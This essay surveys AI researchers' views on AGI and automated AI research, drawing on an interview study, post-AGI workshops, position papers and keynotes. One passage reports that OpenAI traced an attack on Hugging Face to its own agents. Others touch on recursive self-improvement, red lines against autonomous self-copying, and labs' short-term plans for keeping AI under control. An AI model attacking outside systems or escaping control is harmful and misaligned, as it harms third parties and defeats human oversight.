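Seventeen interviewees described roughly the same path. AI first makes researchers faster, then takes over parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally carries out whole cycles of research by itself. The interviewees disagreed mostly about the third stage. Anthropic's estimates of its own work suggest that it has since reached the second.

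Most of the researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to AGI through gradual improvement. The academics were more divided, and several expected large obstacles. Field and colleagues relate the split to culture, incentives and how closely people see the newest models.

Affiliation didn't fully determine researchers' views, however. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, picturing it as a huge search through the choices that go into training a model, with a score to show which ones work. A PhD student was more doubtful, because the hard part is finding groundbreaking ideas, which are rare and often impossible to recognise in advance, and models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional.

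The professor and the student could both be right, because only the professor was describing research with a quick, reliable score. Fifteen interviewees similarly distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and most expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the bottleneck was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can already produce as many ideas as anyone wants. A survey limited to a question about dates would have missed this disagreement.

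The same student also expected that within one or two years AI would find ways to make the main stage of training significantly more efficient. A pollster would probably count the student as a sceptic, even though this forecast is bolder than some enthusiasts would make.

People disagreed about speed for practical reasons too. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power, and five mentioned data. Some saw the computing limits as an engineering problem, while others saw them as a possible barrier to explosive growth. One scientist at a leading company thought self-improvement would take off once models could judge their own answers, because people would no longer slow progress.

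Field and colleagues say in one passage that two interviewees thought recursive self-improvement was impossible, and in another that only one did. Doubts about explosive growth were more common, coming up in 16 conversations. Of the 25 interviewees, 20 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, so at least 11 of them must also have had doubts about explosive growth (20 + 16 − 25 = 11).

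The two views can fit together because interviewees mostly worried that automated research would speed up every other danger from AI, or that regulators would fall behind, and neither worry requires an explosion. A researcher at a leading company objected to the idea that self-improvement will suddenly start once somebody gets it to work, saying it seemed "much more gradual".

### What would change their minds

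The interviewer often asked what evidence would change a person's view. Twenty-two people discussed possible milestones, and coding came up most often.

| Interviewee | Milestone |
|---|---|
| Scientist at a leading AI company | AI completes software tasks that take a person 40 hours |
| Professor in China | AI writes 10,000 lines of code, all of them correct |
| PhD student | AI invents a new approach to the later stage of training and shows that it works on a large model |
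| Scientist at a nonprofit | AI trains a small language model with very little human help, even if it often fails |
| Scientist at a large technology company | AI gets better at judging research ideas in fields it was not trained on |
| Startup founder | AI's abilities even out, so that it is no longer far better at mathematics than at creative writing |
| Another scientist at a leading AI company | AI does things that people can't follow, however well it explains them |

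The first of these comes with a date. The scientist assumed that the length of task AI can complete half the time doubles every four months, and thought that 40 hours might be five doublings away. That makes 20 months, so AI should reach the mark in spring 2027. (METR's 3.1 hours for Mythos can't be compared with this, because that figure requires an 80% success rate.)

Milestones like these are easier to check than a date for AGI. An outsider can check each one without first settling what AGI means, and can see whether the person who named it accepts the result. But because researchers name different milestones, a single achievement is unlikely to convince everyone. An AI that wrote 10,000 perfect lines of code would satisfy the professor, but the startup founder might see it as more evidence that AI's abilities are uneven.

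Outsiders may not be able to check, however. Of the 20 people who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. (The abstract says that 17 of 25 expected more internal use, a figure that can't be derived from this breakdown.) The usual reasons given for keeping models internal were that releasing them would help competitors and that computing power used to serve customers isn't available for research. The startup founder disagreed, arguing that companies have to release good models to show investors growing revenue.

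OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra a year later, but it could still be keeping better models to itself. If those who expected secrecy are right, most researchers at NeurIPS will be using weaker models than the best in existence to judge whether AGI has arrived.

### Red lines or reporting

The interviewer also asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when AI crosses them. In an optional question, the interviewer raised the idea of an international treaty against AI copying or improving itself autonomously. Interviewees were divided on red lines, and even supporters saw problems with them.

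Defining a limit more precisely, for example as a score on a particular test, makes it capture less of the danger behind it. But a vague limit is hard to enforce. A ban on self-improvement, for example, might cover software that only makes other software run faster. One former company scientist said that a limit set too early could block useful work, while one set too late would be useless when people needed it. Another defended the basic idea, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

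Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often before the interviewer had raised it. According to the abstract, the preference was broader, with almost all participants favouring transparency-based measures. The most common proposals were compulsory reports on how far companies have automated AI research and more outside insight into the models they use internally.

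## Workshops and papers that assume or reject AGI

Field and colleagues found some of their interviewees through conference workshops. In summer 2025, sixteen authors published a paper at ICML urging the field to stop treating AGI as its main goal. In April 2026, ICLR held an official workshop on what to do after AGI arrives. Neither the sixteen authors nor the workshop's organizers set out to say when AGI will come, so the paper and the workshop are not clear evidence of whether they think it is near or far off.

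### A workshop that takes AGI as given

ICLR's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* (2026) lists the workshop, P-AGI for short, as a full-day event in the conference's official programme, on 26 April in Rio de Janeiro. P-AGI's *Call For Papers* defines AGI as "a system capable of performing most tasks at or beyond human level", a much lower bar than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

The organisers of P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* asked authors to assume that AGI is widely available and to work out which research would still matter. On the workshop's home page, they ask readers to set aside whether AGI will happen, and say they would rather discuss how research could stay relevant once it has than debate timelines or hype.

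Someone can have good reason to plan for AGI without expecting it. Suppose a doctoral student is choosing between two five-year projects. Project A is worth 10 points if AGI hasn't arrived by the end and nothing if it has. Project B is worth 9 points without AGI and 6 with it. If p is the chance that AGI arrives within those five years, A is worth 10(1 − p) on average and B is worth 9(1 − p) + 6p, so B is better when p is above 1/7, or about 14%. A student who is 80% sure that AGI won't arrive by then should therefore still choose B, and could learn something useful at this workshop.

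The organisers' one claim about what researchers believe is that the main disagreements are shifting from whether AGI is possible to when it will come and what it will mean. They give no figures for this. Nearly a third of Gates's interviewees in early 2022 said at some point that AI able to do every job would never exist. Opinion may well have moved since then, but the organisers' call for papers is weak evidence that it has.

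The workshop is no evidence that AGI exists. Its organisers write about what will matter "if and when" powerful general systems become common, which implies that they aren't common yet. They also invited critiques and speculative work, so a researcher who thought the premise was wrong could have submitted a paper saying so.

Taking part was cheap, too. Papers could be at most four pages long, not counting references and appendices, and authors kept the right to publish them elsewhere. Many of the suggested topics, such as interpretability and theorem proving, would suit an ordinary machine-learning workshop. Others, such as the future of work and machine consciousness, would not. (Although the organisers asked authors to imagine machines that do science, they followed ICLR's policy of not allowing language models as authors.)

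One accepted paper, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026), is about how short-sighted policymaking could cause people to gradually lose control in a world with AGI, "circa 2049" according to the full title. Sahoo models this with linked equations and finds in simulations that the harmful mechanisms operate in economic, political and cultural systems at once and make each other worse.

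An invented example with two systems shows how such feedback works. Suppose people's influence over the economy and over politics would each fall by 2 points a year on its own, and every point lost in one reduces the other by half a point. If both fall by d points a year, then d = 2 + 0.5d, so d = 4, double the loss without feedback. If the reduction were only a tenth of a point, d would be about 2.2 and the feedback would hardly matter. The outcome depends on how strongly the systems affect each other, which nobody can measure until such a world exists. Simulations like Sahoo's can show that a decline follows from certain assumptions, but not that it is likely, and 2049 looks like a setting rather than a forecast.

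The invited talks also varied in how much they depended on the assumption of AGI, from Yang's *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2026) to Sohl-Dickstein's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene* (2026).

ICLR treated life after AGI as a respectable research question by giving the workshop a day, although many people in the field once found such talk embarrassing. We can't infer from this how many ICLR authors expect AGI soon.

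### Workshops that ran beside the conferences

David Duvenaud, who holds a chair at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, and his colleagues have organised a separate series of workshops on the same theme. The first, on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria", was held on 14 July 2025, at the same time as ICML. The organisers chose the participants. The institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes them as a "highly curated mix" from universities, industry, government, philanthropy and research organisations.

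None of the 13 talks was about when AGI will arrive. Joe Carlsmith asked whether cooperative agents could survive competition from "locusts", agents that use every resource to copy themselves. Richard Ngo suggested that very unequal beings might live together as parents and children do. Jacob Steinhardt proposed filling the internet with examples of AI acting on good values, so that later models would learn from them.

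Two speakers openly disagreed. Morgan MacInnes argued that competition over technology sometimes pushes states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied with a game-theory model in which, if there are only two states, both can reach a stable outcome that protects their citizens' welfare. A young field should have this kind of disagreement, but the speakers had little time to defend their claims, since the recorded talks, apart from the two keynotes, average about seven minutes.

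In his *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025), Duvenaud writes that nobody had proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI, and that the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He wished the organisers had pushed speakers to make more precise predictions, even implausible ones, partly so that outsiders could see how undeveloped the thinking is. He also worried that the workshop would make it look as though experts were calmly handling the situation.

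His worry was justified. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's own account opens by saying that the question is no longer whether such a future will arrive, but how to prepare for it. Someone who read only that opening would mistake the workshop for a forecast.

The second workshop took place in San Diego on 3 December 2025, overlapping with NeurIPS. In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* (2025), the organisers invited people from machine learning, political science, economics, history and other fields. They assumed that AI will eventually be transformative and that people will be able to control advanced AI or align it with human values.

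Many AI safety researchers doubt the second assumption, and some of them came anyway. One organiser described a productive tension between people who think alignment is easy and want to solve the remaining problems, and people who think it is hard and hope that such discussions will persuade the world to halt AGI. Evidently, some people who want AGI halted were willing to spend a day discussing a world in which it exists and behaves well, which is better evidence than any call for papers that attendees don't have to believe a workshop's premise.

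The same organiser thought the participants still had no good answers but were beginning to agree on useful ways to approach the problem. An attendee was less positive and recalled little specific discussion of economics or politics, mainly because it is nobody's job to think about these questions.

The organisers scheduled the third workshop separately from the conferences, in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. Their announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, opens with a conditional question, "If we develop AGI, what happens next?" The planned talks included Paul Christiano on "a typical, reasonably-good future", Sean Lavelle on AGI and military instability, and David Krueger, who co-wrote the interview study with Field, on how a pause in AGI development would work.

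None of the three seems to have been part of a conference's official programme. The San Diego workshop was free but by invitation only, and participants didn't need to register for NeurIPS. The Schwartz Reisman Institute doesn't mention ICML in its account of the July event. Citing these meetings as "post-AGI workshops at ICML and NeurIPS" therefore implies an approval that the conferences don't seem to have given. The ICLR workshop is better evidence of what conference organisers find acceptable.

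The two groups overlap. Fazl Barez of Oxford, who spoke in July 2025, and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, whom the organisers announced as a speaker for December, both co-wrote papers at the ICLR workshop. Counting each event as a separate sign of interest would count some people twice.

### The case against AGI as a goal

The ICML position paper is Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*. The authors deliberately give no definition of AGI, because their complaint is that nobody agrees on one. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

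- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume they want the same thing, so they never discuss what the goal should be.
- Supercharging bad science: without a clear target, researchers can present almost any result as progress.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat political and ethical choices as purely technical ones.
- Goal lottery: a goal wins because of money, fashion or luck rather than merit.
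- Generality debt: developers put off deciding what a system is for, because it is supposed to do everything.
- Normalized exclusion: communities and experts outside AI have little say in the goals.

OpenAI is an example of the first trap. It has publicly defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports from December 2024 that its agreement with Microsoft counted AGI as achieved only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet one definition but not the other, so even a single company might have two answers to whether AGI has arrived.

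The trap of bad science concerns how researchers test ideas. In exploratory research they try many things to see what happens, while in confirmatory research they state a prediction beforehand and then check it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on earlier work arguing that most machine-learning papers are exploratory but read as if they were confirmatory. Experiments can't refute a prediction like "this is a step towards AGI", because nobody can say which result would count against it.

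"Generality" has a similar problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings, including doing many different tasks, handling unfamiliar data, and accepting several kinds of input. A model can become more general in one sense and less general in another. The researchers compare putting off a choice between these meanings to technical debt, the extra work programmers create for later by taking shortcuts now.

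They make three recommendations. Researchers should describe their goals much more specifically. The field should pursue many goals by many methods, for example by spreading computing power more evenly instead of spending most of it on AGI. Users, people affected by AI, data annotators and experts from other disciplines should help choose the goals.

The best reply is that researchers should define AGI properly instead of giving it up, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take it seriously. Their main example is the work of Morris and colleagues, who first proposed "levels of AGI" in 2023 and published the idea as a position paper at ICML in 2024. Morris and colleagues separate disagreements about goals, predictions and risks, and suggest levels like those for self-driving cars, where engineers grade how much of the driving a car can do. With levels, researchers can ask how far a system has come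 instead of whether it "is" AGI. (At the same conference, Altmeyer and colleagues published a position paper with the title *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, so ICML was hearing both sides a year earlier.)

Levels of AGI would have helped in September 2026, because OpenAI's president could have said which level GPT-6 Astra had reached and others could have checked. People would still have had to agree on which tasks to include and how to grade a system that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at running a business. But disagreements about those questions are much more useful than one about whether we are in "the AGI era".

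Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. They still prefer to drop AGI as a goal, for three reasons, some better than others.

They argue that people usually want AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, and that unifying the field conflicts with having many specific goals. I think the two conflict less than they suggest.

Medical researchers can all hope to cure a disease while studying different proteins, and graded levels of AGI are themselves a list of more specific goals.

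The second reason Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give is stronger. However carefully researchers define AGI, the words "general" and "intelligence" have associations that help interested parties promise utopia or threaten disaster. The surveys offer some support for this, since AI Impacts' respondents dated HLMI and full automation of labor decades apart even when given written definitions. If researchers pay so little attention to definitions, a better definition of AGI may not change much. This also counts against the paper's advice to be more specific.

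Finally, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field needs one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. This is at least as vague a research target as AGI. People disagree about what benefits them, and a company can claim to benefit humanity as easily as it can claim to be building AGI. The researchers answer that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs, and that democratic processes could settle what counts as a benefit. The first point is fair for a particular product, such as a tool for diagnosing patients, but settling what counts as a benefit democratically would take a great deal of political work that they only sketch.

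According to *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026), a position paper changes what others work on when it offers something concrete that they can use, test or dispute. Levels of AGI meet that standard better than a call to stop treating AGI as the field's goal, because anyone can grade a model and argue about the grade, while it is harder to tell whether a field has dropped a goal.

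The argument does not depend on AGI being far away. A researcher could accept that all six traps are real, expect AGI by 2030 and see that as a good reason to choose better goals now.

### Two titles in 5,630

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues assume that AGI strongly influences AI research. The Atlantic reported that only two of 5,630 papers at NeurIPS 2025 had AGI in the title, a widely quoted figure that seems to contradict this assumption.

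The figure suggests that most conference authors don't use AGI as a term in their work, which fits Gao's finding that many attendees couldn't say what the letters stand for. But authors choose titles to tell other specialists what is in a paper, not what they hope it will lead to, just as an oncologist who wants to cure cancer will still name her paper after the protein she studied.

We can't infer from the count what researchers believe about AGI, because it would probably be small whatever they believed. Even if half of all NeurIPS authors expected AGI within ten years, a paper on a faster way to compress image models would still have a title about compressing image models. The count might have been two, or perhaps ten, out of 5,630.

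A title count also doesn't show which side an author is on. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2025), a paper at the AAAI conference, has "Artificial General Intelligence" in its full title but argues that current neural networks are a poor basis for it. Sublime thinks the danger of the AI race comes from the limits, uses and weak regulation of today's models. A search for the acronym would miss this paper, and a search for the full phrase would count it as a sign of interest in AGI, although Sublime is a sceptic.

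The biggest problem is that researchers study closely related questions under other names. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviews systems that revise their own answers, train on data they generated, carry out AI research and adapt their own harnesses (the software around a model that manages its memory and tools). All of this bears on how soon AGI might arrive, but an author can write about any of it without using the term.

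### What the 2026 workshops are about

ICLR 2026 also hosted the workshop on recursive self-improvement, in the same week and city as the post-AGI one. The organisers accepted 110 papers, according to ICLR's *Accepted Papers*. A search for "AGI" would miss some that anyone interested in the subject would want to read, such as "Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research" and "Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?". Searching for "recursive" or "self-improvement" instead would return papers with little bearing on AGI, such as one about agents that improve academic presentations.

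The ICLR workshop on recursive self-improvement comes closer than the post-AGI workshop to claiming that something has arrived. Its organisers write in the official abstract that recursive self-improvement is moving "from thought experiments to deployed AI systems". On the workshop's site, they call it "no longer a speculative vision" but a concrete systems problem.

But they use the term broadly. Their examples include language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts and robots that correct their controllers using incoming data. Neither necessarily leads to the accelerating progress people usually associate with the term. A system that rewrites its own prompt might raise its test score from 60% to 70%, then 75%, then 77.5%, with each gain half the size of the last. It would keep improving forever but never pass 80%. The organisers seem well aware that self-improvement need not accelerate,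 since they ask for evaluations that make it measurable and say they care about loops that "actually get better". Someone could therefore fully accept their claim and still doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming.

NeurIPS 2026 has no workshop with AGI, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement in its title, going by the list of 102 that NeurIPS published. Agents are far more popular, with 23 titles that mention them. Several workshops deal with AI that does research:

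| Workshop | Site |
|---|---|
| Workshop for Autonomous Machine Learning Research | Sydney |
| AI for Science: Verification in the Age of AI Scientists | Sydney |
| AI for Meta-Science: Scaling and Organizing Science in the Age of AI Scientists | Paris |
| AI & Science: Evolution or Extinction? | Atlanta |

The Sydney workshop on autonomous research is the closest to recursive self-improvement, because it is about AI that does machine-learning research. NeurIPS's *Workshop for Autonomous Machine Learning Research* (2026) gives the date as 11 December and lists four invited speakers. One of them, Sherry Yang, was also on the committee of the ICLR workshop on self-improvement. So the conferences still cover the subject in December, as they did in April, although the term no longer appears in the titles.

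Two of the titles include the phrase "in the age of AI scientists", which assumes about as much as "post-AGI" does. The organisers in Paris explain in their invitation, *NeurIPS 2026 Workshop on AI for Meta-Science*, that they are interested in the consequences for publishing, peer review and reproducibility. A reviewer with too many machine-written papers to read has reason to attend whether or not she thinks the machines should be called scientists.

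Other organisers are less willing to take the label for granted. In ICML's *AI for Science*, the organisers of a 2026 workshop complain that people use "AI Scientists" both for systems that pursue questions without human guidance and for systems that are closer to tools. Without shared definitions and meaningful benchmarks, they write, "we cannot separate marketing from milestones". In NeurIPS's *AI and Science*, the Atlanta organisers similarly want researchers to agree on definitions of success before judging how AI affects science. They plan to bring in philosophers, sociologists, psychologists and anthropologists, which is close to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommended for the field as a whole.

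## What keynote speakers told the conferences

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton researcher who studies the effects of AI, gave a keynote at ICML 2026 on 9 July and published the transcript the following week as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). He agrees that AGI is already here if the term means that today's models are good enough to transform the economy. But he expects the transformation to take a couple of decades, and he argues that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work.

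### Narayanan's four stages

Narayanan's argument comes from "AI as Normal Technology", an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI will spread through the economy roughly as electricity did, in stages that people can influence. Readers often take the word to mean unimportant, although the essay compares AI with the industrial revolution.

| Stage | What happens | Example from software | How to measure it |
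|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Models improve | Language models | Benchmarks |
| Products | Developers turn models into usable tools | AI code editors | Studies of how much a tool helps its users |
| Early adoption | People try the tools and learn how to work with them | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Organisations, jobs and laws change to suit the technology | Software made for a single person or team | Economic indicators |

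The measures come from earlier slides by Narayanan, hosted by the World Bank, which also give figures for early adoption. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that AI made people 25% more productive while they used it (25% of 3.5% is 0.875%). A better model might raise the 25%, but the total gain would stay small until people used AI for much more of their work.

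Narayanan thinks adaptation is the slowest stage and has barely begun, even in software engineering. His main evidence is the history of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners tried to put it where the steam engine had been, but they benefited only after they moved power to wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently, under new labour laws. These changes took 40 years. Narayanan thinks companies that want AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers are repeating the owners' mistake.

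The history of electricity is a good reason to expect a delay, but it isn't a good way to predict how long the delay will last. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories, whereas a company can install new software overnight. Unlike electric motors, AI could also help companies reorganise, for example by rewriting procedures or training staff. But many of the barriers Narayanan lists don't depend on how fast software spreads. Regulators have to change rules that forbid some uses of AI, and somebody has to record what experienced doctors and lawyers know but have never written down.

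### Why better agents have not replaced workers

Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The team measured reliability by whether an agent behaves consistently, handles small changes, detects when it has failed, and avoids irreversible failures.

Consistency matters because two agents with 70% accuracy can be very different. One might succeed every time on 70% of tasks and always fail on the rest, so a company could safely give it the tasks it can do. Another might have a 70% chance of success each time it tries any task. Its chance of doing the same task ten times without a mistake is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes between the two.

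Even a perfectly reliable coding agent would not do a software engineer's whole job. Narayanan divides the job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. Writing and debugging was only about a third of the work to begin with. If AI makes that third ten times faster, the whole job takes

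2/3 + (1/3)/10 = 0.70

of the original time, so the engineer is about 1.4 times as productive. Even if the coding took no time at all, she would be only 1.5 times as productive.

Narayanan's argument depends on AI not speeding up deciding and delivering. By the same calculation, if AI doubled the speed of those two parts as well, the engineer would be 2.7 times as productive, and if it made all three parts ten times faster, the whole job would be ten times faster. Narayanan says AI isn't shortening those two parts, which may even be growing. That was his judgement in July 2026, and better models could change it.

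Higher productivity doesn't necessarily reduce employment, because people may want more of something when it becomes cheaper. Narayanan points out that the number of software engineers grew roughly 10,000-fold while their tools kept improving. Banks opened more branches after cash machines made them cheaper to run, and so employed more tellers. The number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted a decade ago that they would nearly disappear within five years.

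His examples are all occupations that survived. He could also have mentioned telephone operators, most of whom lost their jobs to automatic exchanges. An engineer who is 1.4 times as productive keeps her job if customers want 40% more software, but if she is ten times as productive, they must want ten times as much.

### The exception for self-improvement

Narayanan says at the start of the talk that his framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and he gives recursive self-improvement as his example of what might cause one.

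He then argues that people expect too much to follow from self-improvement. He treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence as separate things, none of which implies any of the others. A company that claims its AI built its own successor might mean that a language model suggested thousands of small changes and kept the ones that worked. Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", and researchers have run such automated searches for better settings for years. Or the company might mean that it had replaced the creativity of everyone in the world who works on improving AI, which would be a far greater achievement.

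He expects the first kind to come much sooner, because AI is better at tasks whose results a machine can check. A program can measure whether a new model is faster, but nobody has a good test of whether an idea is creative. His team was already testing agents on open-ended research problems. He also thinks the obstacles to superintelligence are largely outside the laboratory. A new medicine has to go through clinical trials that take 10 to 15 years, and chaos theory rules out a precise weather forecast for a year ahead, no matter how intelligent the forecaster is.

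By the end of the talk, Narayanan has nearly dropped the exception. He says "there's no world in which" a decision in an AI company's lab will put everyone out of work, which is hard to reconcile with what he said at the start. If self-improvement could cause a discontinuity that breaks his framework, he can't use the framework to rule out sudden job losses afterwards. He has separate arguments for delay, but clinical trials, for example, slow down medicine much more than they slow down accounting or customer support.

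His claim would be wrong if AI learned to do the deciding and delivering as well as the coding, and companies could then reorganise within a few years. New companies might do this faster, since they have no existing staff or procedures to change. He also assumes that people decide where to use AI, which isn't always true. Within days of the keynote, attackers broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI later traced the attack to its own agents. The incident put nobody out of work, but AI affected the world without anyone choosing to deploy it for that purpose.

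It would take an extreme event to prove him wrong, though, because he denies only that *everyone* will *suddenly* lose their jobs. His claim would still be true if AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs in three years, even though that would be a disaster for millions of people.

### What critics have replied

Critics had answered the original essay before Narayanan spoke at ICML. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online reply, argues that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and its author admits to wanting the same. That doesn't count against the essay, since what people want to be true may still be true. The more serious objection is that superintelligent AI may change the world in ways that no earlier technology did, which would make electricity the wrong comparison.

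In June 2025, Narayanan debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, on the Bankless podcast *LIMITLESS* (2025). Kokotajlo thinks that once AI can do AI research, progress could speed up enough to produce superintelligence soon afterwards. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay took Narayanan and Kapoor to mean that AI, like an athlete, can improve itself only in smaller and smaller steps. The reader thought runaway improvement was possible, even likely, but was not convinced by the project's examples of it.

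Nobody has measured whether the gains in AI research as a whole would shrink or grow with each generation of AI. Narayanan's evidence on jobs can't settle this, because it comes from a period when people still did most AI research.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects something very different from what Narayanan does. In May, he wrote in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) that an entirely new class of technology could arrive within two years and bring more change than anyone alive has experienced. He added that slowing down would probably be good if the whole world could coordinate it. Clark knows unreleased models better than Narayanan does, but he also helps run a company that sells AI models.

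### "Co-superintelligence"

Narayanan ended with a vision of "co-superintelligence", in which people who use AI stay ahead of AI acting alone. He argues that in most tasks, people's knowledge and tools limit them much more than their biology does. Someone from the ancient world would think we were superintelligent, although our brains are no better than theirs. Since AI is another tool, improving it also improves what people can do.

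The transcript gives no source for the word, but two researchers at Meta had used it seven months earlier. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that researchers should build AI that does research *with* people instead of AI that improves itself alone. They expect this "co-improvement" to be faster, because AI could help people find new methods sooner, and safer, because people could correct the AI's goals along the way. They propose measuring how well an AI collaborates at each step of research, from choosing a problem to analysing errors, and training it to do better.

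Weston and Foerster, researchers at Meta, use the same word for a future that Narayanan wants to avoid. They expect AI to surpass people at every task in the long run, "by a large margin", and they think successful co-improvement would end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, with people guiding it on the way there. Narayanan hopes people can stay ahead of AI for the foreseeable future, though he concedes that this might become impossible in the distant future.

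If Weston and Foerster are right about the long run, it's unclear why people would still be useful collaborators once AI was better at everything. They want people to remain a necessary part of all decisions. That is reasonable, but companies might have to give up speed for it, and they don't explain what would make companies do so.

### Sutton and Sutskever on the limits of current methods

Weston and Foerster object to proposals for an "era of experience", in which AI learns from its own actions with little human involvement. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), is one of the idea's main advocates. He presented his plan for it at NeurIPS on 3 December 2025.

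In the abstract for his NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton says AI has "to an extent" lost its way as it has become a huge industry. He was harsher in the abstract for his August talk of the same name, Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), where the phrase was "to a large extent". His main complaint is that today's systems can't keep learning. As The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* explains, new information overwrites what they already know, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and over time they lose the ability to learn at all.

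Sutton's proposed system, Oak, would never stop learning. It would build up its knowledge in five steps, which are easier to follow with an invented example of a robot in a kitchen:

1. The robot constructs a feature, a property of the world worth tracking, such as whether the kettle is full.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an "option", a way of acting that fills the kettle from wherever the robot happens to be.
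4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts how long filling the kettle takes and what the kitchen will be like afterwards.
5. It plans with the model, so that it can consider "fill the kettle" as a single step in making tea.

The robot can then construct new features from the old ones and repeat the process with larger tasks. Each weight in the system also has its own learning rate, which the system adjusts. In principle, the system could change settled knowledge slowly while learning new things quickly.

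At the August talk, Sutton said that superintelligent agents are coming and will be good for the world, according to a summary by the blogger galtay, who thought Sutton had not fully worked out his ideas. When Sutton lectured at MIT in May 2026, the student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reported his view that language models are a "dead end" for superintelligence. In an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

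Sutton therefore doesn't belong among those who think AGI is far away. He thinks the industry is using the wrong method, and if researchers adopted his and it worked, superintelligence might come quickly. But Oak is still mostly a plan, whereas language models already do a great deal but may lack something essential.

Narayanan has a similar doubt about current models. He says a person can sleep on a problem and return the next day with a better way of thinking about it, but today's AI can't. He was surprised that researchers who study continual learning mostly try to prevent forgetting instead of helping a system think better over time. Sutton is far more confident than Narayanan that researchers can overcome this limitation.

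Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke at NeurIPS in December 2024, when the conference honoured a 2014 paper he had co-written. He said that pre-training, the industry's main method, would end in the form people then knew. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. He argued that computing power keeps growing, but there is only one internet to take the text from. He expected later systems to reason, act on their own and become harder to predict, and eventually to be superintelligent, but gave no date.

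News reports often summarised this as a claim that AI progress was about to stall, which is nearly the opposite of what he expected. Companies later trained models heavily on problems whose answers a machine can check, and Weston and Foerster already list this among the field's major changes of method. His talk is now mainly useful as historical evidence that a leading researcher saw the limits of one method two years ago and still expected superintelligence.

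### Two talks at the post-AGI workshop

Jeff Clune and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein spoke one after the other at ICLR's post-AGI workshop on 26 April 2026. Clune's talk was titled *Open-Ended, Quality Diversity, and AI-Generating Algorithms in the Era of Foundation Models* (Clune, 2026). "AI-generating algorithms" is his name for a strategy he has promoted for years, in which algorithms rather than people invent most of the parts of a general AI. Clune and Foerster both worked on *The AI Scientist*, a 2024 paper on fully automated research. In their paper, Foerster and Weston now distinguish their work from that approach, saying that the aim should be better research and not a faster supply of papers.

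Sohl-Dickstein's title offered advice to a young investigator "in the first and last days of the Anthropocene", the proposed name for the age in which people dominate the Earth. "Last days" implies that something will soon replace people as the dominant force, which he may have meant as a forecast or a joke. The organisers had asked everyone to assume that AGI exists, so the two titles are weak evidence that either man thinks it does or expects it soon.

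### The mood at a large conference and a small one

The mood was much darker in October 2026 at the Curve, an invitation-only meeting in Berkeley. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a few hundred researchers, lab executives, safety activists, politicians and journalists who were friendly on the surface but felt "fear and dread bordering on panic" underneath.

One panel opened with a scenario for 2027. Early in the year, agents write most of the code at AI companies while people design the experiments. By the middle of the year, agents run most of the experiments, and by the end they set the research agenda. Most people Pariser spoke to seemed to find this believable and thought the process would begin in earnest within three to six months. A friend at a major lab told him that the companies have a plan for keeping AI under control for the next 14 months, but that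 nobody has a reasonable plan for after that.

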